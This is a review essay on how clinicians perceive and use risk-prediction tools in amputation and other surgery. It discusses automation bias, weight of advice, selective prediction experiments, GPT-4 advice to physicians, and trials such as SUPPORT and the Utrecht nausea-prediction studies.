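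Interviewees also argued that tools give only a broad picture of risk, because it is difficult to predict what will happen to an individual. In *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, Rosen, Bader and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 American surgeons who treat emergencies and heard the same argument. One surgeon said that for the individual patient the outcome is either zero or one.

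This is equally true of predictions from experience. A surgeon who thinks "patients like this do badly" is also reasoning from a group, usually a much smaller one, and from memory. It therefore makes little sense to reject the tool for this reason but keep the surgeon's own estimate. The surgeon who made the zero-or-one point still used a calculator about once a month for complex patients.

A better version of the objection is that a tool may leave out something important about a particular patient. A physiotherapist told Prout and colleagues that surgeons can give too much weight to a patient's arriving in a wheelchair, when the patient may have needed it for only six weeks and may have been walking the dog three months ago. A tool that used mobility on admission as a predictor would have the same problem. This is a good reason to depart from the tool's figure for that patient, but not to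 ignore the tool for everyone.

### Amputation as the last option

One surgeon considered prediction tools unnecessary because amputation is the last option anyway. Another thought amputation was not a particularly high-risk operation, especially with a consultant surgeon and a consultant anaesthetist.

The claim about risk is hard to defend. Moody and colleagues found that about 10% of amputation patients die before leaving hospital. In Wong and colleagues' study of inpatient surgery, 1.4% of all patients and 4.3% of vascular patients died in hospital within 30 days. The surgeon may have meant that the operation is short and technically simple, which is fair, but the patients are very ill.

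The argument about the last option is more serious, because a prediction can't improve a decision with only one possible answer. One surgeon interviewed by Rosen and colleagues asked what he or she would do differently if the calculator gave a 30% risk. Others in that study said seeing a high figure before an unavoidable operation only made them feel worse. But the professionals and patients in Prout and colleagues' study described several choices that remain even when the leg can't be saved.

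An anaesthetist and several physiotherapists said that once other treatments had failed, palliation was the only alternative to amputation. Some professionals, looking back on patients who had died soon after the operation, thought palliation might have been better. Death within a year is the long-term outcome that tools predict best, so a prediction could help most with this choice. It would not settle the choice, because the tools estimate survival only for patients who have the amputation.

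The level of amputation is also a choice. Professionals regretted some lower amputations that had failed and led to a second operation, and one patient wished the surgeon had amputated above the knee in the first place. A rehabilitation geriatrician observed that patients can choose the level even when they feel they have no choice at all. In *AMPDECIDE amputation level patient decision aids*, six patients tried out decision aids, and many were surprised that there was a decision to make about the level. All six wanted to know their own risk of death and their own chance of independent mobility. In *Understanding the experience of veterans who require lower limb amputation*, 12 American veterans reported little involvement in the decision to amputate or the choice of level. Existing tools can offer patients only limited help with the level because they predict revision poorly.

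Other choices concern life after the operation. The geriatrician mentioned the choice between using a wheelchair and working towards a prosthesis. The family may also need to adapt the home or find a place in care. These plans depend on what the patient is likely to be able to do, and a wrong prediction can cause needless distress. One patient said the surgeon had predicted a move to a care home, which never happened.

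The last-option argument also doesn't cover the earlier decisions that left amputation as the last option. Professionals regretted having waited too long to amputate. They also regretted long revascularisation procedures that failed, or after which the patient lived only briefly, when an amputation would have taken an hour. A prediction might have been most useful before those procedures, while the surgeon could still choose between them and amputation, though it would also have had to cover patients who keep the leg.

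Two of the patients interviewed had refused amputation despite medical concern about the leg, and were managing with dressings or podiatry and pain relief. They clearly did not think amputation, the surgeon's last option, was their only one.

### How clinicians use the tools

The physiotherapists treated a tool's output as a rough guide. They considered it alongside the patient's medical and social history, the surgeon's opinion and their own experience. They thought tools were most useful to less experienced colleagues, especially when a patient had several illnesses.

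In the PERCEIVE cohort, trainee anaesthetists used a tool for 21% of their predictions of death, and consultants for 11%. Pradhan and colleagues also conclude that trainees use risk calculators more often, but their figures are mixed. More trainees than qualified surgeons used one at least sometimes (62% against 49%), but more qualified surgeons than trainees used one most or all of the time (27% against 11%).

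The least experienced person on the team, such as a junior physiotherapist, may need the BLARt most but may also be the least likely to notice when its prediction doesn't suit the patient.

Clinicians also use tools in conversation, as the anaesthetist did with QRISK. A surgeon interviewed by Rosen and colleagues said that "high risk" might mean 10% to the surgeon and 80% to the patient, and that a calculated figure gave them a common starting point. Other surgeons in that study used calculators to check their own estimates, or to persuade patients to accept a decision they had already made. In the survey by Pradhan and colleagues, 70% of respondents said they were more likely to use a tool when they wanted to dissuade a patient or family from surgery. Surgeons who look up the risk only when they expect it to support their recommendation will rarely learn from the tool that the recommendation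 was wrong.

### Confidence and accuracy

The professionals seemed more confident about predicting long-term mobility than death or complications. Prout and colleagues noticed this especially among physiotherapists, rehabilitation and geriatric specialists, and surgeons. In PERCEIVE, however, clinicians predicted mobility poorly, with a C-statistic of 0.662 for ambulation at one year, compared with 0.715 for death.

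The C-statistics for death and mobility are of different kinds, so comparing them does not show that clinicians were most confident about what they predicted worst. Patients either died or survived, but for mobility Gwilym and colleagues report three groups: patients confined to a bed or chair, patients who used a prosthesis only to stand or transfer, and patients who walked on one. They calculated a C-statistic for each pair of groups and averaged the results.

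The average can hide large differences between the three comparisons. Suppose clinicians separated walkers from patients in a bed or chair with a C-statistic of 0.78, but scored only 0.62 and 0.59 when separating each of those groups from patients who could only stand or transfer. The average would be 0.66, close to the published 0.662. The middle group had only 54 patients, yet it is in two of the three comparisons. A physiotherapist who is confident about telling who will walk from who won't may therefore be more accurate than the published figure suggests.

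There are other reasons not to compare the figures directly. Predicting mobility in categories produces many ties, which can lower the C-statistic. The mobility results also included people who had died. A physiotherapist might have been right that a patient would walk if she survived, but the prediction would have looked wrong if the patient died. PERCEIVE therefore can't establish that clinicians predict mobility less well than death, but it does show that their mobility predictions were too inaccurate to justify much confidence. Nobody has compared individual clinicians' confidence with their accuracy, because the interviews and the cohort were separate studies.

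The lack of feedback that Gwilym and colleagues suspected may keep surgeons confident. Several surgeons told Prout and colleagues that most patients had only one outpatient appointment with them, some weeks after the amputation. It was sometimes by telephone and was mainly to check pain and healing in the stump. Surgeons saw patients again only if there was a problem, and mostly didn't know what the other patients could do. Seeing mainly patients with problems probably also makes surgeons too pessimistic about healing.

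Lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation, because physiotherapists follow patients for longer and were confident too. Most professionals, including surgeons, believed that physiotherapists and occupational therapists were better at predicting long-term outcomes. PERCEIVE supports this only slightly, as predictions of ambulation by physiotherapists and nurse practitioners had a C-statistic of 0.692, compared with 0.674 for those by consultant surgeons.

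### What patients heard, and who decided

Most patients felt that they had been given enough information about their treatment options, but several described very little discussion with the surgeon, and one remembered "only a couple of seconds". Several patients were satisfied with what the surgeon had told them about the risks, some said that the surgeon had covered only the basics or nothing at all, and others could not remember. Poor memory may partly explain these accounts, since many patients were very ill or taking strong painkillers when they made the decision. One surgeon described a patient who had agreed to an amputation, forgotten about it, and been very distressed to wake up without the leg.

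Patients agreed more about rehabilitation. Most said the surgeon had not discussed it, or any other long-term outcome, beyond a general promise of a better quality of life. Some had learned more from physiotherapists and occupational therapists, but still not enough. The geriatrician preferred surgeons to stay vague about rehabilitation, because the rehabilitation team could not keep surgeons' unrealistic promises.

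Professionals often blamed patients for having unrealistic hopes. One surgeon complained that patients expect to be walking within two months, however plainly they are told otherwise. But one patient said a surgeon had predicted they would be walking within two months. In the later interviews, no patient said their expectations had been unrealistic, and patients commonly complained that they lacked support with rehabilitation. This doesn't prove the professionals wrong, because people may not recognise that their past expectations were unrealistic, but some of those expectations may have come from the consultation.

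Prout and colleagues also report paternalism among surgeons. One patient felt the surgeon was "pushing and pushing" for amputation and that the patient's own opinion hardly mattered. Some surgeons believed they knew the best option and that it was right to say so. One didn't think they had ever made a wrong decision, and another dismissed shared decision-making as an "academic construct" because patients nearly always ask what the surgeon would do.

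That surgeon had a point about the patients. Most patients interviewed believed that an amputation should go ahead if the surgeon thought it was best, and one had argued with their surgeon that the decision was not the patient's to make. Most professionals thought they did share decisions. A surgeon who makes a recommendation when a patient asks for one is not necessarily being paternalistic.

The patient usually can't see what the recommendation is based on. One surgeon explained that surgeons and geriatricians often form a view from the risks and likely outcome, then present the information in a way that favours it. The surgeon's own prediction therefore shapes the decision even if nobody has used a tool or mentioned a number to the patient. In PERCEIVE, surgeons tended to overestimate the risk of death.

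## What happens to a clinician's judgement when a tool's number appears?

Suppose a surgeon thinks a man with gangrene has a 50% risk of dying within a year of an above-knee amputation. She opens a prediction tool, which gives 20%, and she settles on 35%. She had to notice the tool's number, decide what it referred to, compare it with her own estimate and revise that estimate. She still has to choose what to recommend. PERCEIVE recorded only clinicians' final estimates, so the evidence on these steps comes from other areas of medicine, mostly from experiments with vignettes (descriptions of patients, usually written).

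### From noticing to choosing

Clinicians in a vignette experiment are shown the tool's number, but on a ward it may sit in a part of the record that no one opens. A surgeon may also look it up only when she expects it to support her judgement. The number can also influence her more than she realises. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, a radiologist warns of "letting the AI change the radiologist's level of suspicion without realizing it".

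The surgeon then has to work out what the 20% refers to. A 30-day risk, such as the one Vascular POSSUM gives, doesn't contradict her estimate of 50% for the whole year. The 20% also depends on the treatment earlier patients received, which a clinician can easily guess wrongly.

A clinician can compare the tool's number with her own estimate only if she has made one. If she sees the tool's number first, she may never find out what she would have thought without it. When the two differ, she also needs to ask why. She may have seen something that the tool doesn't take as an input, or overlooked something that it includes.

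A surgeon who revises a tool's estimate can count the same fact twice. Suppose a patient would have a 20% risk of death if he were not on dialysis, and dialysis multiplies the odds of death by 2.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.625, which is a risk of 38%, and the tool displays 38% because dialysis is one of its predictors. If the surgeon then adjusts for dialysis again, the odds become 1.56 and the risk 61%. She should adjust only for what the tool leaves out, so she has to know which predictors it uses.

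There is experimental evidence of this error among radiologists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they also treated them as statistically independent of their own information. When a radiologist and an AI have read the same X-ray, treating their assessments as independent counts some of the same information twice and makes their agreement seem stronger evidence than it is. The two errors don't reliably cancel out, because underweighting does most harm when the radiologist and AI disagree, and double counting does most harm when they agree.

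Finally, she has to choose. If she would amputate at 50% as well as at 35%, her revision changes nothing.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure reliance on a number with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{tool's estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

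The surgeon's weight is (35 − 50)/(20 − 50), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she had kept her own estimate, and a weight of 1 that she had adopted the tool's. A weight above 1 would mean that she had moved past the tool's figure, and a weight below 0 that she had moved away from it.

The measure becomes unstable when the two estimates are close. A surgeon who starts at 22%, sees the tool's estimate of 20% and ends at 25% has a weight of −1.5, though her estimate moved only three points. If the two estimates are identical, the weight is undefined, although the agreement may well have made her more confident.

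The weight measures reliance, but not whether the reliance was right. The surgeon's weight is 0.5 regardless of how many people die within the year in a large group of patients who resemble this man in everything that she and the tool know about him. If 20% of them die, she should have moved all the way to the tool's figure, but if 50% die, she should have kept her original estimate.

Even a surgeon's average reliance on a tool over many patients doesn't show whether that reliance is appropriate. If she always moves her estimate halfway towards the tool's number, she relies on it as much when it is wrong as when it is right. If her reliance were appropriate, she would give the tool more weight for patients whose outcomes it predicts better than she does. To detect that, researchers have to include patients for whom the tool is wrong, and some do not. *Explainable AI decision support improves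 accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct, and in such a study clinicians look better the more they rely on the tool.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

Three ideas from psychology make different predictions about the weight.

Automation bias is following a tool's output when it is wrong, despite contrary evidence that the clinician has or could get. Clinicians with this bias would be expected to give a tool's advice a lot of weight even when the advice is bad.

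Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than human judgement. It would lead clinicians to give a tool's number little weight. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) summarises the general research. A 2015 study found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed people. A 2019 study found conditions under which people preferred algorithmic judgement, and another 2019 study found more aversion for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. If so, a physiotherapist might resist a prediction about walking more than a surgeon would resist one about death. But these were not studies of clinicians at work.

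Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to whichever number came first. A surgeon who had already committed to 50% would move too little after seeing the tool's 20%, so the weight she gave the tool would be low. If she saw the tool's 20% first, her estimate would end up near it. Under anchoring, the tool's influence therefore depends on the order, whereas under aversion it is low in either order.

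Clinicians may give a tool's prediction little weight because it comes from an algorithm (aversion) or because they have already settled on their own estimate (anchoring). To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary whether clinicians see the prediction before or after making their own estimate, or present the same advice as coming from a colleague. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underweight AI predictions. People often call this kind of result algorithm aversion, but the radiologists might have underweighted a colleague's opinion just as much.

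### Surgeons who changed the estimate and kept the recommendation

The most relevant experiment for surgeons, *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* (Sacks et al., 2016), gave a national sample of American surgeons vignettes of four patients for whom the best treatment was uncertain. For each patient, the surgeons estimated the risks and benefits of operating and of not operating, and rated how likely they were to recommend an operation on a five-point scale. The study randomly assigned 384 surgeons to receive only the vignettes and 395 to also receive figures from a risk calculator.

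The table gives the surgeons' average estimates of the risk of serious complications or death after surgery. The last column divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between the first group's estimate and the calculator's. This is a rough weight of advice for the whole group, since each surgeon made only one estimate.

| Vignette | Calculator | Surgeons without it | Surgeons with it | Share of the distance moved |
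|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked blood supply to the bowel | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% | 0.53 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% | 0.37 |
| Obstructed small bowel | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% | 1.11 |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% | 0.57 |

Surgeons without the calculator estimated higher risks than the calculator in every vignette, which fits the pessimism that PERCEIVE found. The estimates of surgeons who saw the calculator's figure were closer to it, by roughly half the gap in two vignettes and about a third in another. The 1.11 means little because the gap was only 3.5 points to begin with. Strong aversion to the calculator would have produced much smaller shifts, and copying it would have closed the gap completely. Anchoring is harder to judge. The surgeons saw the calculator's figure before giving any estimate, so it could have anchored them, but sensibly taking the figure into account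 could give the same averages.

Surgeons also differed in how far they moved toward the calculator's figure, though the average was about halfway. In the case of blocked bowel circulation, the standard deviation of their estimates was 23.2 points without the calculator and 20.2 with it. If every surgeon had moved 53% of the way to the same figure, the standard deviation would have shrunk by 53%, to about 11 points. Some surgeons probably moved most of the way to the calculator's figure while others ignored it.

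The recommendations did not change, even though the calculator had lowered the perceived risk of surgery in all four vignettes. Both groups averaged 3.7 out of 5 for the likelihood of recommending an operation.

One likely reason is that the calculator predicted what would happen after surgery but not what would happen without it. A companion paper, *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), found that perceived risks and benefits together explained 39% of the variation in decisions to operate. Surgeons who saw more risk in *not* operating were 32.7 percentage points more likely to operate. The amputation tools also don't predict what would happen without surgery.

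The 39% is a correlation, though, and the decision may partly determine the reported risk. A surgeon who has already decided to operate may report a low risk for the operation and a high one for waiting. In that case, correcting the reported risk would not change the decision.

A later experiment with urologists had a similar result. According to UroToday's *The Effect of Visual and Numeric Risk Information on Surgeon Behavior*, the urologists' perceptions of risk varied widely, and numbers and graphics reduced that variation without substantially changing their recommendations. A follow-up conference abstract, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, proposes that surgeons act on the gist of a risk, its simple overall meaning, such as "dangerous but necessary". A surgeon can lower an estimate from 65% to 44% and still consider the risk "dangerous". This is plausible,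 but a surgeon using a numerical threshold would also make the same recommendation if both estimates fell on the same side of it, so unchanged recommendations alone don't show that gist was responsible.

Neither experiment can show that the surgeons were wrong to keep their recommendations. The researchers had chosen patients for whom the best treatment was uncertain, and a vignette has no outcome to check the decision against.

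### When the tool is wrong

Experiments on diagnosis do have correct answers, so they can test automation bias directly. The Hospitalist describes a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, in which 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. On the first two vignettes, which they judged without AI, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw six with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

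The standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. On these figures, a tool biased for more than about one patient in five would lower accuracy overall, since a 2.9-point gain for each of four patients roughly offsets an 11.3-point loss for the fifth.

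Clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations, only slightly less than without the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that looked at low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The explanation images highlighted this, and Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice and disregard the predictions.

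That trial is three years old and tested only one kind of explanation, but later evidence for explanations of this sort is not much better. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when the researchers added a highlighted image, and the last increase could easily be due to chance. A list of the predictors behind an amputation risk might help a surgeon avoid counting dialysis twice, but these experiments give no reason to think it would help her spot an error in the prediction.

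### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

A tool could also withhold predictions that are likely to mislead and leave those decisions to the clinician. Developers usually evaluate this with simulations, which assume that clinicians who know a prediction has been withheld will decide just as they would without a tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians.

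Each clinician treated nine patients with breathing failure from the same three conditions. The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every prediction or only some of them. Where the researchers withheld a prediction, the screen showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Before starting, clinicians in the second group had to confirm they understood that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

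The table covers only the conditions whose predictions the researchers had marked for withholding, nearly all of them wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians the mostly wrong predictions lowered their accuracy from 62% to 50%, which is clear evidence of automation bias. If they had followed every marked prediction, their accuracy would have fallen to about 11%, the share of those predictions that were correct. The actual fall was roughly a quarter as large, so clinicians as a group were far from following the tool blindly. As with the surgeons, the average could come from many clinicians who were slightly swayed or a few who copied everything.

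Withholding the predictions removed the unneeded treatment, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, as many as when they saw wrong predictions and significantly more than without AI. Overall accuracy was still lower than without AI, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that, despite the check beforehand, clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. A clinician who saw "heart failure: likely" may also have felt that she had found the cause and stopped looking, though these patients often had more than one. Similarly, an amputation tool might give a risk of death but leave the risk of revision blank because revision is so hard to predict. A surgeon could wrongly take the blank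 to mean that revision is unlikely.

The experiment favoured withholding because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions, then added a few correct ones to imitate imperfection. A real tool would have to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, which can be low even when a prediction is wrong. However, the clinicians had little practice with the tool, which may have worked against withholding. Those who had used decision support before missed only 2 percentage points more of the needed treatments than they did without AI, while those who had not missed 13 points more. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

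The wrong predictions also lowered accuracy more among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (18 points) than among physicians (10 points). Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance.

### Advice from a language model

Unlike a risk calculator, a language model can give reasons and answer questions. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 50 American physicians would change their minds after advice from GPT-4. The physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, randomly assigned to be either a white man or a Black woman, both played by actors, and answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each answer they received GPT-4's advice, which was prepared beforehand for two of the questions and given in open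 conversation for the other two, and could then change their answer.

After the physicians saw the advice, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white male patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black female patient. They changed many of their answers, even though they had committed to them before seeing the advice. Strong anchoring to their first answers, or strong aversion to the advice, should have prevented this.

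The study randomised only the patient's race and sex. Every physician received the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from the chance to think again. Goh and colleagues also had to describe the heart tracing to GPT-4 in words, and their description pointed out a subtle abnormality that physicians had to find for themselves. The researchers doubt that this affected the result.

More importantly, the experiment used a single patient and advice that was mostly right. Only 12% of the physicians answered the first question correctly, by sending the patient to the emergency department. Most chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. When Goh and colleagues repeated the prompt in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended that same stress test. If the physicians had received that answer and been just as open to advice, many would have kept their original mistake. The models have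 changed a great deal since, but studies should still test clinicians with wrong advice.

Goh and colleagues summarise two earlier randomised trials in which giving physicians access to a language model, compared with conventional resources, did not significantly improve diagnosis but did improve treatment decisions. Decisions about amputation differ from those in the trials because the advice would usually be a probability. Physicians in the chest pain study could ask GPT-4 why a particular drug was not the right answer, whereas a surgeon shown "20%" can't ask follow-up questions.

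### What a perfectly rational clinician would learn

The errors described so far are failures of reasoning or attention. But a clinician who reasons perfectly can still make a worse decision with an accurate tool than without one if she is mistaken about how its developers made it. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a Bayesian clinician, who holds beliefs with different degrees of certainty and revises them by the rules of probability when she sees new evidence.

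In their first example, a tool predicts that a cancer patient will live two months. If the patients in the tool's training data had minimal treatment, intensive treatment might prolong this patient's life. But if they had the most intensive treatment available, more treatment is unlikely to help, and palliative care is the kinder choice. The same reasoning applies when a tool predicts that an amputee has a 20% chance of walking. A good rehabilitation programme could raise that chance if earlier patients had little rehabilitation, but if they all had intensive rehabilitation, 20% may be close to the best achievable chance.

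The clinician in the model also treats the prediction as evidence about the treatment. Suppose she believed that the earlier patients had all been treated and that treated patients live for 6 to 12 months. A prediction of two months would then surprise her. She can conclude that some of the earlier patients were untreated after all, which favours treating this patient, or that the treatment works less well than she thought, which does not. In the model's first step, she revises all these beliefs together. In the second, she uses them to estimate what treatment would do for this patient and decides whether to treat.

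Nyberg and colleagues simulated a clinician choosing between 10 and 20 units of chemotherapy. In their simulation,

$$\text{months of survival} = 12 - 0.1 \times \text{weight} + \text{effect} \times \text{dose}$$

plus some random variation. The clinician knows the formula but is unsure of the effect, which is really one extra month per unit. She gives the higher dose if she expects it to add more than five months.

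A simplified calculation shows how the clinician can go wrong. Earlier patients who weighed 80 kg received 12 units of the drug on average, so the tool predicts that a new patient of that weight will live for 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months. Without the drug the patient would live for 4 months, so the clinician attributes the other 12 to the treatment. If she knows that the usual dose was 12 units, she infers that each unit adds one month. She then expects ten more units to add ten months, and rightly gives the higher dose.

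Now suppose she wrongly believes the usual dose was 30 units. She divides the same 12 months by 30 and infers that each unit adds 0.4 months. Ten more units seem to add only four months, so she gives the lower dose, and the patient loses ten months of expected survival. If she had started with the right idea of the drug's effect and never seen the tool, she would have given the higher dose.

This calculation assumes that the clinician is certain of the past dose and that the prediction fully determines her estimate of the treatment's effect. In the full simulations she was unsure of both, but the pattern was the same. The tool's prediction improved outcomes when she was wrong only about the treatment's effect, because it corrected that mistake. If she was wrong only about past treatment, the prediction could make her decisions worse than with no tool.

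She needed to know how doctors had treated the patients in the data. Without that, better reasoning would not have helped, and neither would better calibration, because the prediction of 16 months was already correct for patients treated as the earlier ones were. Clinicians therefore have a practical reason to read a tool's documentation, and developers have a reason to write it properly.

The model shows that clinicians can harm patients this way, but not how often real clinicians do. It uses simulated patients, simple linear relationships and one prediction at a time. Few surgeons would revise their view of a treatment after seeing a single number, and a surgeon who learns less from the tool than the perfect reasoner does would also be less misled by it.

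In amputation, for example, a surgeon who wrongly assumes that AMPREDICT-Mortality's cohort included people who kept the leg could take a low predicted risk as a sign that it is safe to wait. Nyberg and colleagues propose asking future users what they believe about a tool's training data, simulating the decisions that would follow, and correcting the beliefs that lead to harm. They note that this approach would need testing with real users, because it assumes that people revise their beliefs roughly as modelled. A simple first step would be to ask surgeons what treatment they think the patients in the tool's training data received.

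## Does a prediction change what clinicians do in routine care?

In the vignette experiments, surgeons who saw a calculator's figure lowered their estimates of risk but recommended surgery as often as before. Clinicians on a ward may likewise believe a prediction but have no reason to act on it, because a prediction changes what they do only if it moves their estimate past the point where another option becomes better.

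### The decision threshold

That point is called the decision threshold. Suppose a surgeon is deciding whether to send a patient to a high-dependency unit after an amputation, where nurses could catch a serious complication early. Let p be the probability of a complication and B the benefit of the unit to a patient who has one. Let H be the harm of sending a patient who doesn't, which includes the slower start to rehabilitation and the bed that someone else needed. Sending the patient is the better choice on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, and the two are equal at the threshold:

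$$p^* = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A tool that lowers the surgeon's estimate from 40% to 20% doesn't change the decision, but one that lowers it from 12% to 8% does. Even an accurate tool may therefore change few decisions if most patients' estimates are far from the threshold.

Clinicians rarely put numbers on B and H, but the ratio H/B can be calculated from the risk at which they would treat. *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2016) reports the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery at which anaesthetists in Utrecht would give a preventive drug. The median was 30%, so H/B is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. An anaesthetist with that threshold regards an unnecessary dose as a little less than half as bad as a necessary dose is good. In one of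 the study's two groups, the middle half of the answers ran from 20% to 50%. Two anaesthetists who both believe a predicted risk of 35% may therefore treat the patient differently without either misunderstanding the number.

The formula requires the patient's risk without the treatment being considered. Amputation tools don't estimate risk without amputation, so they are better suited to later decisions, such as how closely to monitor the patient.

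### Prognoses alone: SUPPORT

*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported the results of SUPPORT, an American study in five teaching hospitals. Of the patients in the study, 47% died within six months. The study began with two years of observation, during which only 47% of physicians knew when their patients preferred to avoid resuscitation, and physicians wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders in the last two days of the patient's life.

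The researchers then ran a trial with 4,804 patients, randomising physicians by specialty group. Physicians in the intervention group received each patient's estimated chance of being alive on each day of the next six months, the likely outcome of resuscitation, and a prediction of disability at two months. A trained nurse also talked repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff about the prognosis and the patient's wishes.

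The intervention changed very little. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation, compared with 37% in the control group. Physicians did not write do-not-resuscitate orders more often or earlier (adjusted ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15), and patients in both groups spent about the same number of days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died (0.97, 0.87 to 1.07). Physicians may have become slightly better at knowing which patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, but reported pain was, if anything, slightly worse.

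Failure to deliver the prognoses can't explain this. Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, found that the prognosis reports reached the team on time, on the third day, in 83% of cases. They conclude that the intervention was implemented "vigorously and completely", which seems overstated for the patients' preferences, though fair for the prognoses. In the first week, 56% of patients had given no account of their own preferences, and only 39% of the accounts from the other patients reached the team on time, so the team had a timely account from about one patient in six. Interviews with relatives and other surrogates did better, at 72%.

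Many physicians therefore had a good estimate of p but little information from the patient about B and H. A 30% chance of surviving six months may be a reason for one patient to continue intensive care and for another to stop. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* proposes software that combines SUPPORT's survival model with a simple method for eliciting a person's preferences about hospice care. The software's developers had not yet evaluated it in clinical use.

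*Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, a protocol for a later study, gives another explanation, which is that most intensive care units continue aggressive treatment by default and SUPPORT's approach to changing physicians' behaviour was too narrow. The two explanations are compatible. A physician who is unsure what the patient wants, and works in a unit where treatment continues unless someone stops it, can read an accurate prognosis and leave treatment unchanged.

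### A risk alone, and a risk with a recommendation

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) compares two studies of the same model in one Utrecht department. Clinicians saw only the model's prediction in the first study and also received advice in the second. The model uses age, sex, smoking, the type of operation and a few other facts to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, which are much less serious than death in intensive care. Before using it, the researchers adapted it to their hospital, which raised its C-statistic from 0.62 to 0.68 and its calibration slope from 0.57 to 1.00.

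In the first study, published in 2014, the researchers randomised 79 anaesthetists who together treated about 12,000 patients. One group saw each patient's predicted risk on screen throughout the operation, with no advice about what to do. The other group worked as usual. The analysis covered the 57 anaesthetists who had treated at least 50 patients each.

Anaesthetists who saw the predictions matched their preventive treatment more closely to risk. However, 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting within 24 hours, compared with 43% of patients whose anaesthetists did not see the predictions. The odds ratio was 0.97 (0.87 to 1.10), so the difference could easily be due to chance. The table shows four of the ten bands of predicted risk. Choosing an intravenous anaesthetic over an inhaled one counts as a preventive treatment.

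| Predicted risk | No preventive treatment (usual care / risk shown) | Two or more treatments (usual care / risk shown) | Nausea or vomiting (usual care / risk shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 75% / 82% | 1% / 2% | 18% / 20% |
| 33–37% | 45% / 51% | 8% / 12% | 38% / 34% |
| 42–47% | 42% / 39% | 9% / 21% | 44% / 44% |
| 59–81% | 23% / 12% | 23% / 52% | 69% / 68% |

The anaesthetists in the usual-care group already gave more treatment to higher-risk patients, which limited how much the tool could help. Those who saw the predictions also didn't follow their own treatment thresholds closely. The typical threshold was 30%, so nearly every patient with a predicted risk of 42–47% should have been given drugs, yet 39% received none. Some of these patients may have had good medical reasons to avoid them.

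The change in treatment was also small. The full figures give an average of about 0.66 preventive treatments per patient under usual care and 0.75 when the anaesthetist saw the risk. The adjusted analysis gives a rate ratio of 2.0, which suggests a doubling, but the raw average rose much less. The researchers had planned for a drop in nausea of ten percentage points, and had assumed that each drug would lower the risk by a quarter. On that assumption, an extra 0.1 treatments per patient would prevent nausea in about one patient in 100, which is too small an effect for even this trial to detect.

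This doesn't explain the result for patients at the highest risk. They received about half a treatment more on average, which should have lowered their rate of nausea by eight or nine percentage points, but the rate fell by only one. Kappen and colleagues suggest that the drugs may work less well than expected, or that the model may not predict well enough, but they could not tell these explanations apart.

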